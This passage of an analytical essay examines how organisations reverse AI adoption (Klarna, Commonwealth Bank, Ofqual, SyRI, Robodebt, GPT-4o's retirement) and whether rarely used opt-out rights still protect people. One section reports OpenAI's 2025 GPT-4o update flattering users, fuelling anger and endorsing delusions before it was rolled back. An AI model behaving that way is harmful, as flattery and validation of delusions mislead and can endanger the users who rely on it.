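The bank kept cutting jobs. The union had counted more than 1,000 cuts in 2026 by late September, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The bank said more than 500 of those affected had moved into other roles. Many of the jobs were in technology, so the figures don't show that the 45 customer-service staff lost their jobs after all. The heads of Australia's four largest banks were due to answer a parliamentary committee's questions about AI and offshoring in November, according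 to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the most famous example of a firm returning to human customer service. In December 2023, it stopped hiring anyone except engineers. By the following May, its chatbot was helping with two-thirds of customer-service requests and doing the work of 700 full-time agents, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. Klarna estimated that the chatbot would add $40 million to its profit that year. But in May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality".

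Klarna had never relied on AI alone, although EMARKETER called this a sharp reversal. According to heise online's *After AI offensive*, several thousand human agents supplied by contractors were still working in its customer service. Klarna was now testing a group of its own remote workers and hoped they would eventually replace the contractors' agents, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. The new workers would therefore mainly replace other humans. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna would still not replace other employees who left.

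Klarna kept the chatbot in service, and by late 2025 said it did the work of 853 agents. In November 2026 the company announced another AI assistant, which finds and buys products for customers (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). Customers' main gain in 2025 was Siemiatkowski's promise that they could always reach a human. Klarna seems not to have published what the change cost.

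### Two withdrawals within days

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and the new version flattered its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model endorsed delusional statements. The results of OpenAI's pre-release tests had looked good, although a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

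Users soon posted examples online, and on 28 April OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reported that free users had it back by the next day and that paying users would follow. It put ChatGPT's active users at 500 million. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collected feedback.

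OpenAI did not publish the cost, but the rollback was about as cheap as one can be. The company still had the earlier model, and nobody had lost a job or forgotten a skill in three days. It did not bring the faulty update back, and it has since retired GPT-4o. However, OpenAI only replaced one version of a model with another, so the rollback isn't evidence of how hard it would be for ChatGPT's users to stop using AI.

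England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had to quickly drop its grading algorithm in August 2020. The government had cancelled that summer's A-levels, the exams on which universities base most of their offers, because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual's software then set the final grades, mainly from those rankings and the school's results in earlier years. Its statistical formula was much simpler than modern AI but raised a familiar problem, since a strong student at a historically weak school could get a lower grade because earlier students there had done poorly.

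When students received their results on 13 August, nearly 40 percent of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Some students lost university places, and there were protests outside the education ministry. On 17 August, the government decided to give each student the teacher's estimate if it was higher.

When Ofqual dropped its grading algorithm in 2020, it could not go back to exams, but it already had teachers' estimates on file, so it could issue new grades without new staff or data. About 38 percent of A-level grades were then A or A*, compared with about 25 percent a year earlier, and universities had to find room for more students than they had expected. Ofqual did not bring the algorithm back; teachers decided the grades again in 2021, and exams resumed in 2022.

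### The Dutch SyRI system

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) took years to stop. It linked government records such as those on work, tax, benefits, housing and debts, then flagged people for officials to investigate for fraud. For example, very low water use could suggest that someone who claimed to live alone was living elsewhere with a partner.

SyRI had a legal basis from 2014, but agencies hardly used the system. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020) reports that they started five projects under the new law and cancelled three of them. It also cites a newspaper investigation that found no new fraud had been detected.

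Civil-society groups and two individuals sued the state in March 2018. Almost two years later, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because outsiders could not check how the system chose people. Officials checked for false positives before passing on a name, but the court found this safeguard insufficient. It ordered the state to pay €3,250.51 towards the other side's costs, which must have been a small fraction of the total cost of the litigation. It refused to order the government to destroy all the data it had collected or to reveal its risk models.

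The government did not appeal. In Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), a letter to the lower house of parliament, the responsible state secretary wrote that no SyRI projects were running and that no agency had asked for a new one for some time, and conceded that the system had not proved its worth. Officials dropped a project to develop it further, according to minutes from Rijksoverheid (2022), the Dutch central government. The court had therefore ended a system that the government had almost stopped using, which probably made the ruling much easier to accept.

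The same letter announced plans for a new tool and said agencies should continue their other joint work against fraud. The court had left in place the more general law that lets agencies share data. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* later found that agencies were still profiling residents of dozens of low-income neighbourhoods, and that they treated being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare as one sign of risk. Legal experts and some of the groups that had won the SyRI case considered this a slightly altered SyRI.

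The social affairs minister responded to these findings by announcing an outside review. According to a later Tweede Kamer paper, an evaluation began in December 2022 and would examine some neighbourhood projects that were still running. In a similar earlier case, SyRI's forerunner, Waterproof, had been unlawful on privacy grounds. AlgorithmWatch reports that the government later solved that problem by passing the law that created SyRI.

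### What made reversal easier

| Reversal | Time in use | What the organisation could go back to | How people noticed the harm | Outside pressure | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's flattering update, 2025 | 3 days before the rollback began | The earlier model | In their own chats, within days | Public complaints | ChatGPT, with the earlier model |
| A-level grades, 2020 | 4 days | Teachers' estimates | On results day | Student protests | No grading algorithm |
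| Commonwealth Bank's job cuts, 2025 | About 2 months for the bot, 1 for the planned cuts | Staff who had not yet left | Staff saw calls rising within weeks | A union and a tribunal case | The bot, apparently |
| Klarna's customer service, 2025 | More than a year | Contractors' agents, plus new hires | Service got worse | None that Klarna acknowledged | The chatbot |
| SyRI, 2020 | About 6 years under the 2014 law | Ordinary fraud investigations | With difficulty, because SyRI did not notify people it flagged | A lawsuit | Similar profiling |

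None of these organisations had to rebuild a workforce it had lost. This fits the idea that a fallback makes reversal possible, but five reversals can't prove it. An organisation that wanted to go back but had nobody left to do the work would not appear in the table.

In each case, one body could also decide for everyone, though the Dutch government acted only after a court forced it to. Almost any organisation has this control over its own software, so it doesn't explain why some organisations withdraw a system and others keep it. Having a single decision-maker would matter far more if thousands of firms had separately adopted the same kind of AI, because no single firm could then return the whole industry to the earlier way of working.

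How visible the harm was seems to better explain how quickly the systems were reversed. Anyone could read a strange reply from ChatGPT or compare an A-level grade with the teacher's estimate, and both systems were withdrawn within days. People screened by SyRI usually didn't know they had been. Its limited use may also have helped keep it running, because a system that affects few people attracts few complaints.

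Visible harm and public protest may not be enough to reverse adoption. From 2016, under a welfare scheme called Robodebt, the Australian government used software to average people's annual income across the year, and it demanded money back when the averages suggested they had earned too much to qualify for their benefits. Many had done nothing wrong, but averaging misrepresented the income of casual workers, who may earn a lot one month and nothing the next. By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many false debts. The government could have ended the scheme on its own, and officials could have gone back to checking payslips. It kept the scheme until November 2019, when it conceded a court case, and in 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million.

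Robodebt resembles the hypothetical benefits office that counted only its own share of the harm. The government expected to collect money, while the people who received the notices bore most of the harm. Because the government didn't feel that harm, reversing the scheme depended on outside pressure, which was too weak for three years.

Zillow, an American property website, needed no such pressure. It began buying and reselling houses in 2018, using algorithms to help set the prices. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff, after writing down the value of its houses by $304 million. Zillow had bought the houses with its own money, so it bore the losses from its pricing mistakes. It kept the automated price estimates on its website, where an error costs it much less.

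Courts, unions and protesters therefore seem to matter most when the harm falls on people outside the organisation, or on employees with little power inside it. The students, benefit claimants and bank staff all needed their help. Klarna and OpenAI had commercial reasons to act, because dissatisfied customers could leave. The threat of leaving puts less pressure on an employer and almost none on a welfare office.

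### The part played by individual rights

None of the five reversals came from individuals using a personal opt-out. People could not opt out of SyRI, and the Hague District Court found the claims of the two individuals who sued inadmissible because they had not shown that SyRI was likely to have processed their data. People could ask whether they were in the register of flagged cases, but the government did not notify those who were. The groups in the case won because Dutch law let them sue on behalf of the public.

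The other cases left even less room for a personal right. ChatGPT users could complain about the new version of GPT-4o or choose a different model, but they could not restore the old version themselves. Students in England were supposed to be able to appeal, but Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. Two days later, the change of policy made most such appeals unnecessary. The Commonwealth Bank's staff acted through their union. Klarna must know how many customers asked for a human, and those requests may have influenced Siemiatkowski, but the company has not said so.

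Robodebt shows how a system can continue despite successful individual challenges. In 2017, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled in several cases that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, so the rulings helped only the people in those cases, and it kept sending notices. The case it conceded in 2019 also had a single claimant, Deanna Amato, but legal-aid lawyers had brought it as a test of the whole method. One person's claim can lead to a rollback if a court uses it to rule on the system and the ruling applies to other people, as the SCHUFA credit-scoring case also suggests.

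### Firms that stop using AI

News reports are a poor guide to how often organisations reverse AI adoption. A clinic that lets the licence for a disappointing tool lapse has no reason to announce it, and an organisation that would like to go back but can't afford to has made no change to announce.

Press coverage can also make reversals look larger than they are. On 1 November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* listed Klarna and Ford among companies rehiring staff after AI disappointed them. Klarna's change of course was by then 18 months old, and the company launched its new shopping assistant later that November. Information Age's 2025 report on the Commonwealth Bank had also cited Klarna, along with IBM. The same few names could keep coming up because reversals are rare, or because reporters reuse well-known examples.

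Surveys of companies report far more abandoned AI, but much of it never reached ordinary use. S&P Global Market Intelligence found in 2025 that 42 percent of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17 percent a year earlier. The average organisation had scrapped 46 percent of its proofs of concept (small trials) before production. Companies lose little by stopping at that stage. A high failure rate may be a good sign if it means that companies are testing AI properly before they rely on it.

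Measuring how often firms withdraw established AI systems requires panel data, which follow the same firms over time, but official statistics mostly give the share of firms using AI on a particular date. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 13.5 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024 and 20 percent did in 2025. In a group of 1,000 such firms, the number of users would have risen from 135 to 200. The published percentages would be the same whether 65 firms started using AI and none stopped, or 92 started and 27, a fifth of the original users, stopped.

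The US Census Bureau could measure how many firms stop using AI, because it questions each firm in its business survey every 12 weeks for a year, but it regularly publishes only the share using AI. Among firms with more than 250 employees, that share fell from about 14 percent to about 12 percent in the summer of 2025. More large firms may have stopped than started, or a slightly different group may have answered. Neither America nor Europe seems to have a regular official figure for the share of AI-using firms that stop.

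Even a reliable figure of that kind would miss most of the reversals described above. The surveys generally ask whether a firm uses AI at all, and Klarna, the Commonwealth Bank, OpenAI and Zillow could have answered yes before and after their reversals. Business surveys also leave out Ofqual and the Dutch ministries, which are not firms. To find out how often organisations reverse established use, a survey would have to ask which AI systems they had relied on for at least a year, which they had since switched off, and who or what does the work now.

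## Does low use show that a right is worthless?

Even a complete count of opt-outs, appeals and rollbacks wouldn't show whether the rights behind them work. The exercise rate is the product of two numbers:

exercise rate = b × q

Here b is the share of people for whom adoption has gone badly and who would be better off reversing it, and q is the share of those people who do. For the benefits office, b was the chance that its adoption would go badly. Very different populations can produce the same rate of 1 percent.

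| People who would be better off leaving (b) | Share of them who leave (q) | Exercise rate | People left behind, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 1% | 0 |
| 5% | One in 5 | 1% | 40 |
| 30% | One in 30 | 1% | 290 |

The right works perfectly in the top row but hardly at all in the bottom row. The equation also assumes that nobody leaves by mistake. If some contented people opt out because of a false rumour, b could be lower than the exercise rate.

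### Evidence that separates contentment from failure

People rarely use a right they have never heard of, so surveys of awareness give an upper limit for q. Suppose 1 percent of customers opt out and 5 percent know that they can. Then one in five of the informed customers has opted out, so perhaps 20 percent of all customers would opt out if they knew they could. That estimate is probably too high, since people who already want to opt out are more likely to find out how.

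Another approach is to make opting out easier and see how many more people do it. If a company replaces a long form with one button and opt-outs rise from 1 to 15 percent, the form was stopping many people who wanted to leave. But if a form was enough to stop them, they may have lost little by staying.

Opting out of data sales takes almost no effort at The Weather Company, which runs weather.com, because it treats an automatic signal from someone's browser as an opt-out. Corren found that the company reported about 2.7 million opt-outs by Californians in 2021, compared with some 20,700 requests for deletion. It may have counted the signal on every visit, so a person who checked the forecast twice a week could appear about 100 times. If it did, and everyone who opted out visited that often, they would number about 27,000, not much more than the number who asked for deletion.

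Forced choices measure preferences more directly. In the Philippine recruitment experiment, 22 percent chose a human and 5 percent ended an AI interview. If people who prefer a human are better off with one, this implies a q of roughly 0.23. The job-offer results suggest that some of those applicants were mistaken about being better off with a human.

Complaints are more useful for identifying obstacles than for measuring b, because people who don't know about a right, or who think using it is hopeless, are also unlikely to complain. But if an airport officer wrongly tells a traveller that face scans are compulsory, even one complaint reveals an obstacle that can't be identified from the opt-out rate.

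The success rate of appeals is informative only if we also have some idea how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong. In Medicare Advantage, appeals changed about 9.6 percent of all refusals. If all the other refusals were correct, then q, the share of wrong refusals that were appealed, was 1. If one in ten of the others was wrong, q was about 0.52. If about four in five were wrong, as among the appealed ones, q was only 0.12. An independent reviewer could estimate how many were wrong by reopening a random sample of unappealed refusals.

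Corren uses errors in credit reports to roughly estimate how many people might need a right to delete data. In a national Federal Trade Commission study, 26 percent of participants found at least one potentially important error in their credit reports, and between 10 and 21 percent had confirmed errors. If other companies' files contained errors even half as often, at least 5 percent of people would have a reason to ask for deletion. At more than nine in ten of the firms in Corren's data, no more than 1 percent asked, which would make q at most 0.2.

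The comparison is loose, as Corren acknowledges. An error in a credit report can prevent someone from getting a mortgage, while an advertiser's wrong guess about their hobbies may do them no harm. Deletion is also a strange way to fix an error, although California's privacy act gave residents no right to have data corrected until January 2023.

Corren doubts that low use shows companies are treating people's data well. Data breaches and scandals suggest otherwise, and people who have never asked what a company holds on them can't judge how well it behaves. This is a good reason not to assume people are content when the harm is hidden from them, as when a scoring system wrongly marks someone down. The argument applies less to an office worker who sees the AI assistant's mistakes every day and keeps it switched on.

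### How an unused right can still protect people

A right that few people use can still be valuable if it protects them from a rare disaster. If one person in 1,000 uses a right each year to prevent a $50,000 loss, the right saves an average of $50 per person per year. Corren gives the example of someone who needs a website to remove intimate images or details that a stalker is using.

Like house insurance, a rarely used right is valuable only if it works when disaster comes. For that to happen, the victim has to recognise the harm, find the right and get an answer in time. Insurers handle claims every day, so customers can find out whether they pay. But if people rarely use a right to human review, they may not discover that it doesn't work until someone urgently needs it.

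Even people who never leave can benefit if their supplier fears that they might. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a declining organisation by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. He thought a firm benefited from having both alert customers, whose departure warns it of a problem, and inert ones, whose continued spending gives it time to recover.

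Suppose a supplier earns $10 a year from each customer and could earn $12 by making an AI feature compulsory. If 20 percent of its customers would leave over the change, its income would fall to $9.60 per original customer, so it drops the plan. Nobody exercises the right to leave, yet it has protected every customer, including the 80 percent who would have accepted the feature.

The result changes if the supplier can treat the objectors separately. It could make the feature compulsory for most customers and offer the old product at the old price to anyone who starts to cancel. It would then earn $12 from 80 percent of customers and $10 from the rest, an average of $11.60, so the change would be profitable. Microsoft's Classic plan could work this way. Such an offer helps the alert customers, but their threat to leave no longer protects everyone else.

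Hirschman also worried that the customers who care most about quality might leave first, so the firm would no longer hear their complaints. An AI opt-out could have this effect, because the borrowers who most distrust a scoring system have less reason to press the lender to improve it once a person handles their applications.

Few people leave whether the threat of leaving is effective or empty, so the supplier's behaviour is better evidence of a right's worth than how often people use it. England's health-records opt-out was a real threat, since the government postponed its plan after refusals surged in 2021. In cloud computing, the threat seems empty, since AWS and Microsoft have earned high profits for years while hardly any customers switched.

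Corren doubts that data rights currently put much pressure on companies. If enough people used them, companies would have an incentive to improve their practices to avoid the cost of handling requests, and opt-outs would shrink the databases companies profit from. Neither effect is likely to be large at the rates of use Corren found. Corren's doubt seems justified for an ordinary year, but not for a year like 2021 in England.

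Unused rights can also protect people through the courts. In *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, the privacy scholar Solove contrasts data rights with the constitutional right to free speech. One person's free-speech case can get a law struck down for everyone, but persuading a company to delete your data usually changes nothing for anyone else. The SCHUFA and Robodebt cases showed that a claim about automated decisions can affect other people too, as a free-speech case can.

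A right can work even if very few people sue, but one of them has to learn of the harm, find the money or a sponsor, refuse a private settlement and win a ruling on the method itself. Otherwise the organisation can accept individual defeats and keep using the method, as happened at first with Robodebt.

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to value a right even if nobody uses it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives arbitrarily, even if that person never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Similarly, a lender that could use a machine to refuse anyone, without giving reasons or hearing objections, would have arbitrary power even over the applicants it approves. It would have less of that power if applicants could force it to justify a decision.

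Pettit's argument applies only if people can use the right without depending on the organisation's goodwill or fearing its reaction. Some travellers in the airport survey accepted a face scan because they feared the consequences of refusing, so the right hardly made them less dependent on the officer. A product setting that the supplier can remove at will doesn't meet Pettit's standard either.

The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, however, have argued that arbitrary power reduces people's freedom only to the extent that it makes interference more likely. If so, the value of an unused right again depends on what would probably happen without it.

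### Why an unused right may protect nobody

A right to delete data does nothing until someone sends a request, which is Corren's main argument against relying on data rights. A speed limit, by contrast, protects even pedestrians who have never heard of it. A company can also refuse a deletion request, and people usually can't check whether it has done what it promised. Corren cites studies in which data about people who had opted out continued to circulate.

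The prohibition in the GDPR's Article 22 escapes this criticism because it needs no request. The British right to human intervention does not.

Solove adds that people can't use these rights often enough to control what happens to their data. They would have to deal with hundreds or thousands of organisations, then repeat their requests as those organisations collected more data. Making one request a year to each of 500 organisations would take 125 hours if each request took 15 minutes. Even someone with the time would struggle to weigh the immediate benefit of a service against a vague future risk.

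People also cannot fully protect themselves by withdrawing their own data. Solove points out that a machine-learning system's decisions reflect the data of everyone in its dataset. If the woman in Lyon had her records removed from a lender's training data, the lender could still score her using patterns it had learned from other borrowers.

When people don't use their rights, some commentators take it as proof that they don't care about privacy. Solove considers this unfair, because the law gives people an impossible amount of work and they are then blamed for not doing it. Solove would keep the rights as "a supporting actor" and put more weight on duties that apply to every organisation, whether or not anyone makes a request. For example, besides giving people a right to correct errors in their records, the law can require organisations to keep those records accurate.

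In *Privacy's Rights Trap*, Waldman (2022) argues that individual rights "crowd out necessary reform". Legislators who have given people an opt-out right can say they have dealt with the problem, while companies keep the business model that caused it. Waldman also thinks such rights encourage people to see privacy as their own responsibility rather than the company's.

It is hard to test whether rights displace stronger laws, because nobody can observe what legislators would have done without them. Britain's change to its rules on automated decisions fits Waldman's account, but it doesn't show that having individual rights led Parliament to drop the general ban. The GDPR has combined such rights with prohibitions since 2018, so the two can coexist. Corren finds that the rights are failing but still wants to keep and improve them alongside other regulation.

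The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen offers a way to judge a right without counting its users. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he distinguishes formal permission to do something from a real opportunity to do it. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but only the one who is fasting could choose to eat.

Two borrowers who never ask for a human review can differ in whether they were able to ask. One has read the notice, could write a persuasive letter and would get an answer within a week, but prefers another bank's offer. The other can't read the language of the notice and needs the money tomorrow. Sen's distinction between what people do and what they are able to do explains why raising the exercise rate for its own sake is a mistake. A bank could double that rate by giving customers more to complain about, but it would do more for their freedom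 by making reviews quick and easy to request, even if few people then asked for one.

### When leaving alone makes people worse off

So far, b has included only the people who would be better off if they alone reversed. Others might lose by reversing on their own but gain if everyone reversed together. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "product market trap" for a product that people feel pressure to use because others use it, although they would prefer it not to exist.

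In 2023, the researchers tested for such traps among more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much money students would want to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked the same question assuming that all the other participants at the student's university had been offered money to stop too. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or want to be paid, for all the participants to stop, themselves included. The students had a reason to answer carefully because the researchers might act on their answers with real money.

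| Average value for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment that users wanted for stopping alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment that users wanted when others had also received an offer to stop | $39 | $37 |
| Amount that users would pay for all participants to stop | $24 | $6 |
| The same amount, averaged over users and non-users | $43 | $9 |

The average user wanted $55 to leave TikTok by themselves, but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. Non-users would have paid even more, which suggests that other students' use made non-users worse off. Users who wanted everyone to leave most often said they stayed because they feared missing out.

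*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports that 92 percent of TikTok users wanted payment to leave alone, while 60 percent would have paid for everyone on their campus to leave. So b, the share who would gain, is at most 0.08 for leaving alone but 0.6 for leaving together. Even if everyone who would gain by leaving alone did so, most of those who wanted TikTok gone from their campus would still be using it. They would stay because leaving alone would make them worse off, not because of ignorance, inertia or a difficult form.

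The students may not have been typical, since only 57 percent of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46 percent for Instagram, agreed to take part in the study of giving up the app. The collective switch-off would happen only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45 percent. But those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so doubts about the plan probably didn't cause the result.

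The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps to check whether students would pay to stop other people from using almost any app. Students wanted to keep map apps even when everyone would lose them together. When asked a simpler question about TikTok, only 33 percent of its users said they would prefer a world without it, compared with the 60 percent who would have paid for everyone to stop for four weeks. Some of those willing to pay may have wanted only a temporary break.

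A person who leaves alone may also have worse alternatives than people who leave together. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that users valued other social apps substantially more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if only they left. The other apps are presumably more useful when friends move to them too.

AI could create similar traps where people compete with one another. If a teacher grades essays on a curve, a student who gives up AI may get a lower mark, even if the whole class would rather write without it. A job applicant may feel forced to use AI because rivals can send 100 polished applications in an evening. But many uses of AI don't create this trap. For example, a patient who refuses AI note-taking loses nothing when other patients accept it.

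The evidence for AI traps is still thin. Zhang and Lee (2026), in *The Comparative Trap*, surveyed 396 users of generative AI in China. Those more inclined to compare themselves with others reported more fear of missing out and more problematic AI use. We would expect this in a trap, but the link is only a correlation, and people can fear missing out on something they are glad exists. Researchers could run an experiment like the one with TikTok and ask students what they would pay for their whole class to stop using AI.

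### How low use ended access to GPT-4o

A supplier may treat low use as a reason to remove an option. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that one Reddit post accusing the company of a "bait-and-switch" received 10,000 upvotes. Within days, chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. Fortune (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI would watch how many people used the model when deciding how long to keep it.

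*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who had built their work around the model, learning its quirks and developing prompts and processes to suit it. Paying customers in particular objected to losing control over the tools they worked with. A newer model with better test scores didn't necessarily replace what they had lost.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models now had more of the personality and creative ability that users had liked, and that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. Those users had 15 days to prepare, although, according to ITPro, Altman had promised "plenty of notice".

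OpenAI didn't say whether the 0.1 percent referred to all ChatGPT users or only to those who could choose the model. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could use the model selector. If OpenAI counted everyone, and one user in 20 was a subscriber, then 2 percent of those who could choose GPT-4o used it each day. The share who used it at least once a week would be higher.

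A small percentage of ChatGPT's users can also be a large number of people. Willison reports 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1 percent of that is 700,000. This estimate is rough because it applies a daily percentage to an earlier weekly total.

The way OpenAI offered GPT-4o probably also reduced its use. After August 2025 it was no longer the default, so people had to pay and then select it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) adds that OpenAI confirmed in September that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of the user's choice. This gave people who valued GPT-4o for those conversations less reason to select it.

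This doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to retire the model. Most users may well have preferred GPT-5.2, and Wu notes that OpenAI had presented lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. But the 0.1 percent figure doesn't measure how many people would have chosen GPT-4o if it had been as easy to reach as the newer models, or how much the remaining users would lose.

Protest didn't save GPT-4o a second time. Gizmochina (2026) reports that more than 22,000 people signed a petition and that a few subscribers cancelled. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026, though one person could have written many of them. In August, everyone who relied on GPT-4o lost it at once and without warning. By February, most of them had probably moved to newer models, so OpenAI risked losing far fewer subscribers.

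Businesses and universities kept access to GPT-4o in customised versions of ChatGPT for longer, until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end on 14 January 2027.

Users were still campaigning to save GPT-4o in October 2026. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes one supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. OpenAI would not have to release its training data or keep running the model. Anyone with suitable computers could keep using GPT-4o, even if few others wanted it.

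The dispute was about a choice between AI models, and nobody was trying to return to working without AI. OpenAI moved people's old GPT-4o conversations to newer models. But the same reasoning could end a human alternative. Suppose a benefits office keeps five caseworkers for claimants who don't want to use its software, and only 0.1 percent of claimants ask for them. A manager could call that a waste of five salaries. But closing the service would also take it away from claimants who have not needed it so far, including those whose claims the software will wrongly reject next year.

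## What would make a right to reverse usable?

More claimants might ask for those five caseworkers if they could do it with one click. Reducing the effort required is often the cheapest way to make a right usable, and California has recently tried this on a large scale.

### One request instead of hundreds

Since 1 January 2026, Californians have been able to use a free website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), to tell every data broker registered with the state to delete their data. *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Update* (Rosemblat and Andrusov, 2026) reports more than 345,000 requests by 15 July, equal to just under 1 percent of the state's population. Each request goes to more than 580 brokers.

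According to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026), 145 of about 570 brokers received no deletion requests from Californians in 2024, and another 130 received fewer than 100. Brokers now have to check their records against hundreds of thousands of requests. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) confirms that brokers were processing these requests by October, but the agency doesn't seem to have published how much data they have deleted.

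Most people who used DROP did so early. PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks* gives the total for 27 February, and CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) puts it at more than 300,000 by 2 June. The pace fell from about 4,200 people a day to about 600, then recovered to roughly 1,000 a day by mid-July. The state spent $7.9 million on publicity, or about $23 per request, excluding the cost of the website. Jason Bier, a lawyer for one of the brokers, told Bloomberg Government that regulators misjudge what consumers want. The slowdown somewhat supports that view, though many Californians have probably still never heard of DROP.

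Global Privacy Control is a browser signal that sends every website a person visits a request not to sell or share their data. California requires companies to obey it. For *Generalizable Active Privacy Choice*, Zimmeck, Kuller and colleagues had 410 Americans try different versions of the setting for about a week. People who had to decide separately for each new site typically made 76 choices, while those who could apply one choice to all future sites made 6. Most people in the first group didn't need separate choices, since 77 percent of them opted out on at least four-fifths of the sites.

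Nobody seems to know how many people use the signal. In a survey for *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control*, 94 percent of participants said they would turn it on. Briefly's *Axeptio Launches Global Privacy Control (GPC) Support* quotes an estimate that about 1 percent of Americans have an active signal, while FlexyConsent's *Global Privacy Control (GPC) Signal* (2026) estimates that 8 to 15 percent of American web traffic carries it. Both estimates come from sellers of compliance software, and the second includes browsers that send the signal by default. Better evidence may come after 1 January 2027, when a California law described in National Law Review's *CALPRIVACY WRAPPED* (2025) will require browsers to include the setting.

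Making a request easier also achieves little if companies ignore it. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* examined sites that appeared to sell or share data and that recorded visitors' opt-outs in a checkable form. In April 2024, only 45 percent of them fully honoured the Global Privacy Control opt-out signal. Dinzeo (2026), in *Google, Meta, Microsoft systems fail to honor opt-out signals, audit says*, describes an audit that found more than 124,000 advertising cookies set after users had opted out. The signal still has some effect. Research quoted in W3C's *WG New Spec* found that it initially cut one class of cookies by 30 percent on average.

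People could use a similar signal to tell lenders and insurers that they want a person to decide. But human review takes staff, whereas a company can delete data or stop selling it without providing a replacement. The lender with 100,000 refusals a year needed two or three reviewers when 300 applicants asked for review. If a one-click signal raised the number of requests to 20,000, the lender would need between 130 and 200. Without them, it would have to make applicants wait or let reviewers approve the machine's decisions without reading the files.

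### Questions people have to answer

One-click tools don't help people who never think to use them. Apple addressed this in April 2021 by requiring apps to ask permission before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. iPhone users could already limit tracking in their settings, and industry estimates suggest that between a fifth and a third of American users had done so. In the first weeks after the change, the analytics company Flurry found that only about 4 percent of American users allowed tracking. Another company, AppsFlyer, put the share at around 40 percent because it counted different apps and users. Even by the higher figure, most people refused tracking once apps had to ask.

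The question was expensive for companies that depended on tracking. Meta told investors that Apple's change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. The question also gave Apple power over its rivals, because Apple wrote both the question and the rules for asking it. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in 2025, partly because people who agreed to tracking by other companies' apps had to confirm their consent a second time. An AI supplier that designed the question about its own product would have the opposite incentive, and could make refusing more awkward than agreeing.

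A bank could ask customers whether they want AI or a person to assess their loan applications, much as the recruiter in the Philippines asked job applicants. But people who met such questions in every app, clinic and shop would soon stop reading them. In Zimmeck and colleagues' trial, about 58 percent of people who had to answer site by site said the questions had not disrupted their browsing, compared with 98 percent of those who chose whole categories of website at the start. Another group answered separately for only its first ten sites, usually within eight hours, and still found the experience more disruptive than did people who chose a general privacy level at the start.

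Fewer, broader questions are therefore better. A person might say once that they want a human to decide on loans and medical treatment but don't mind AI answering questions about deliveries. Communications of the ACM's *Beyond the Checkbox* makes a similar case for putting privacy choices in browsers and operating systems instead of on each website. It also accepts that people need at least a brief interruption to make an intentional choice. For expensive purchases, that interruption can be a spoken notice or a contract that lapses unless the buyer confirms it.

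### Permission that expires

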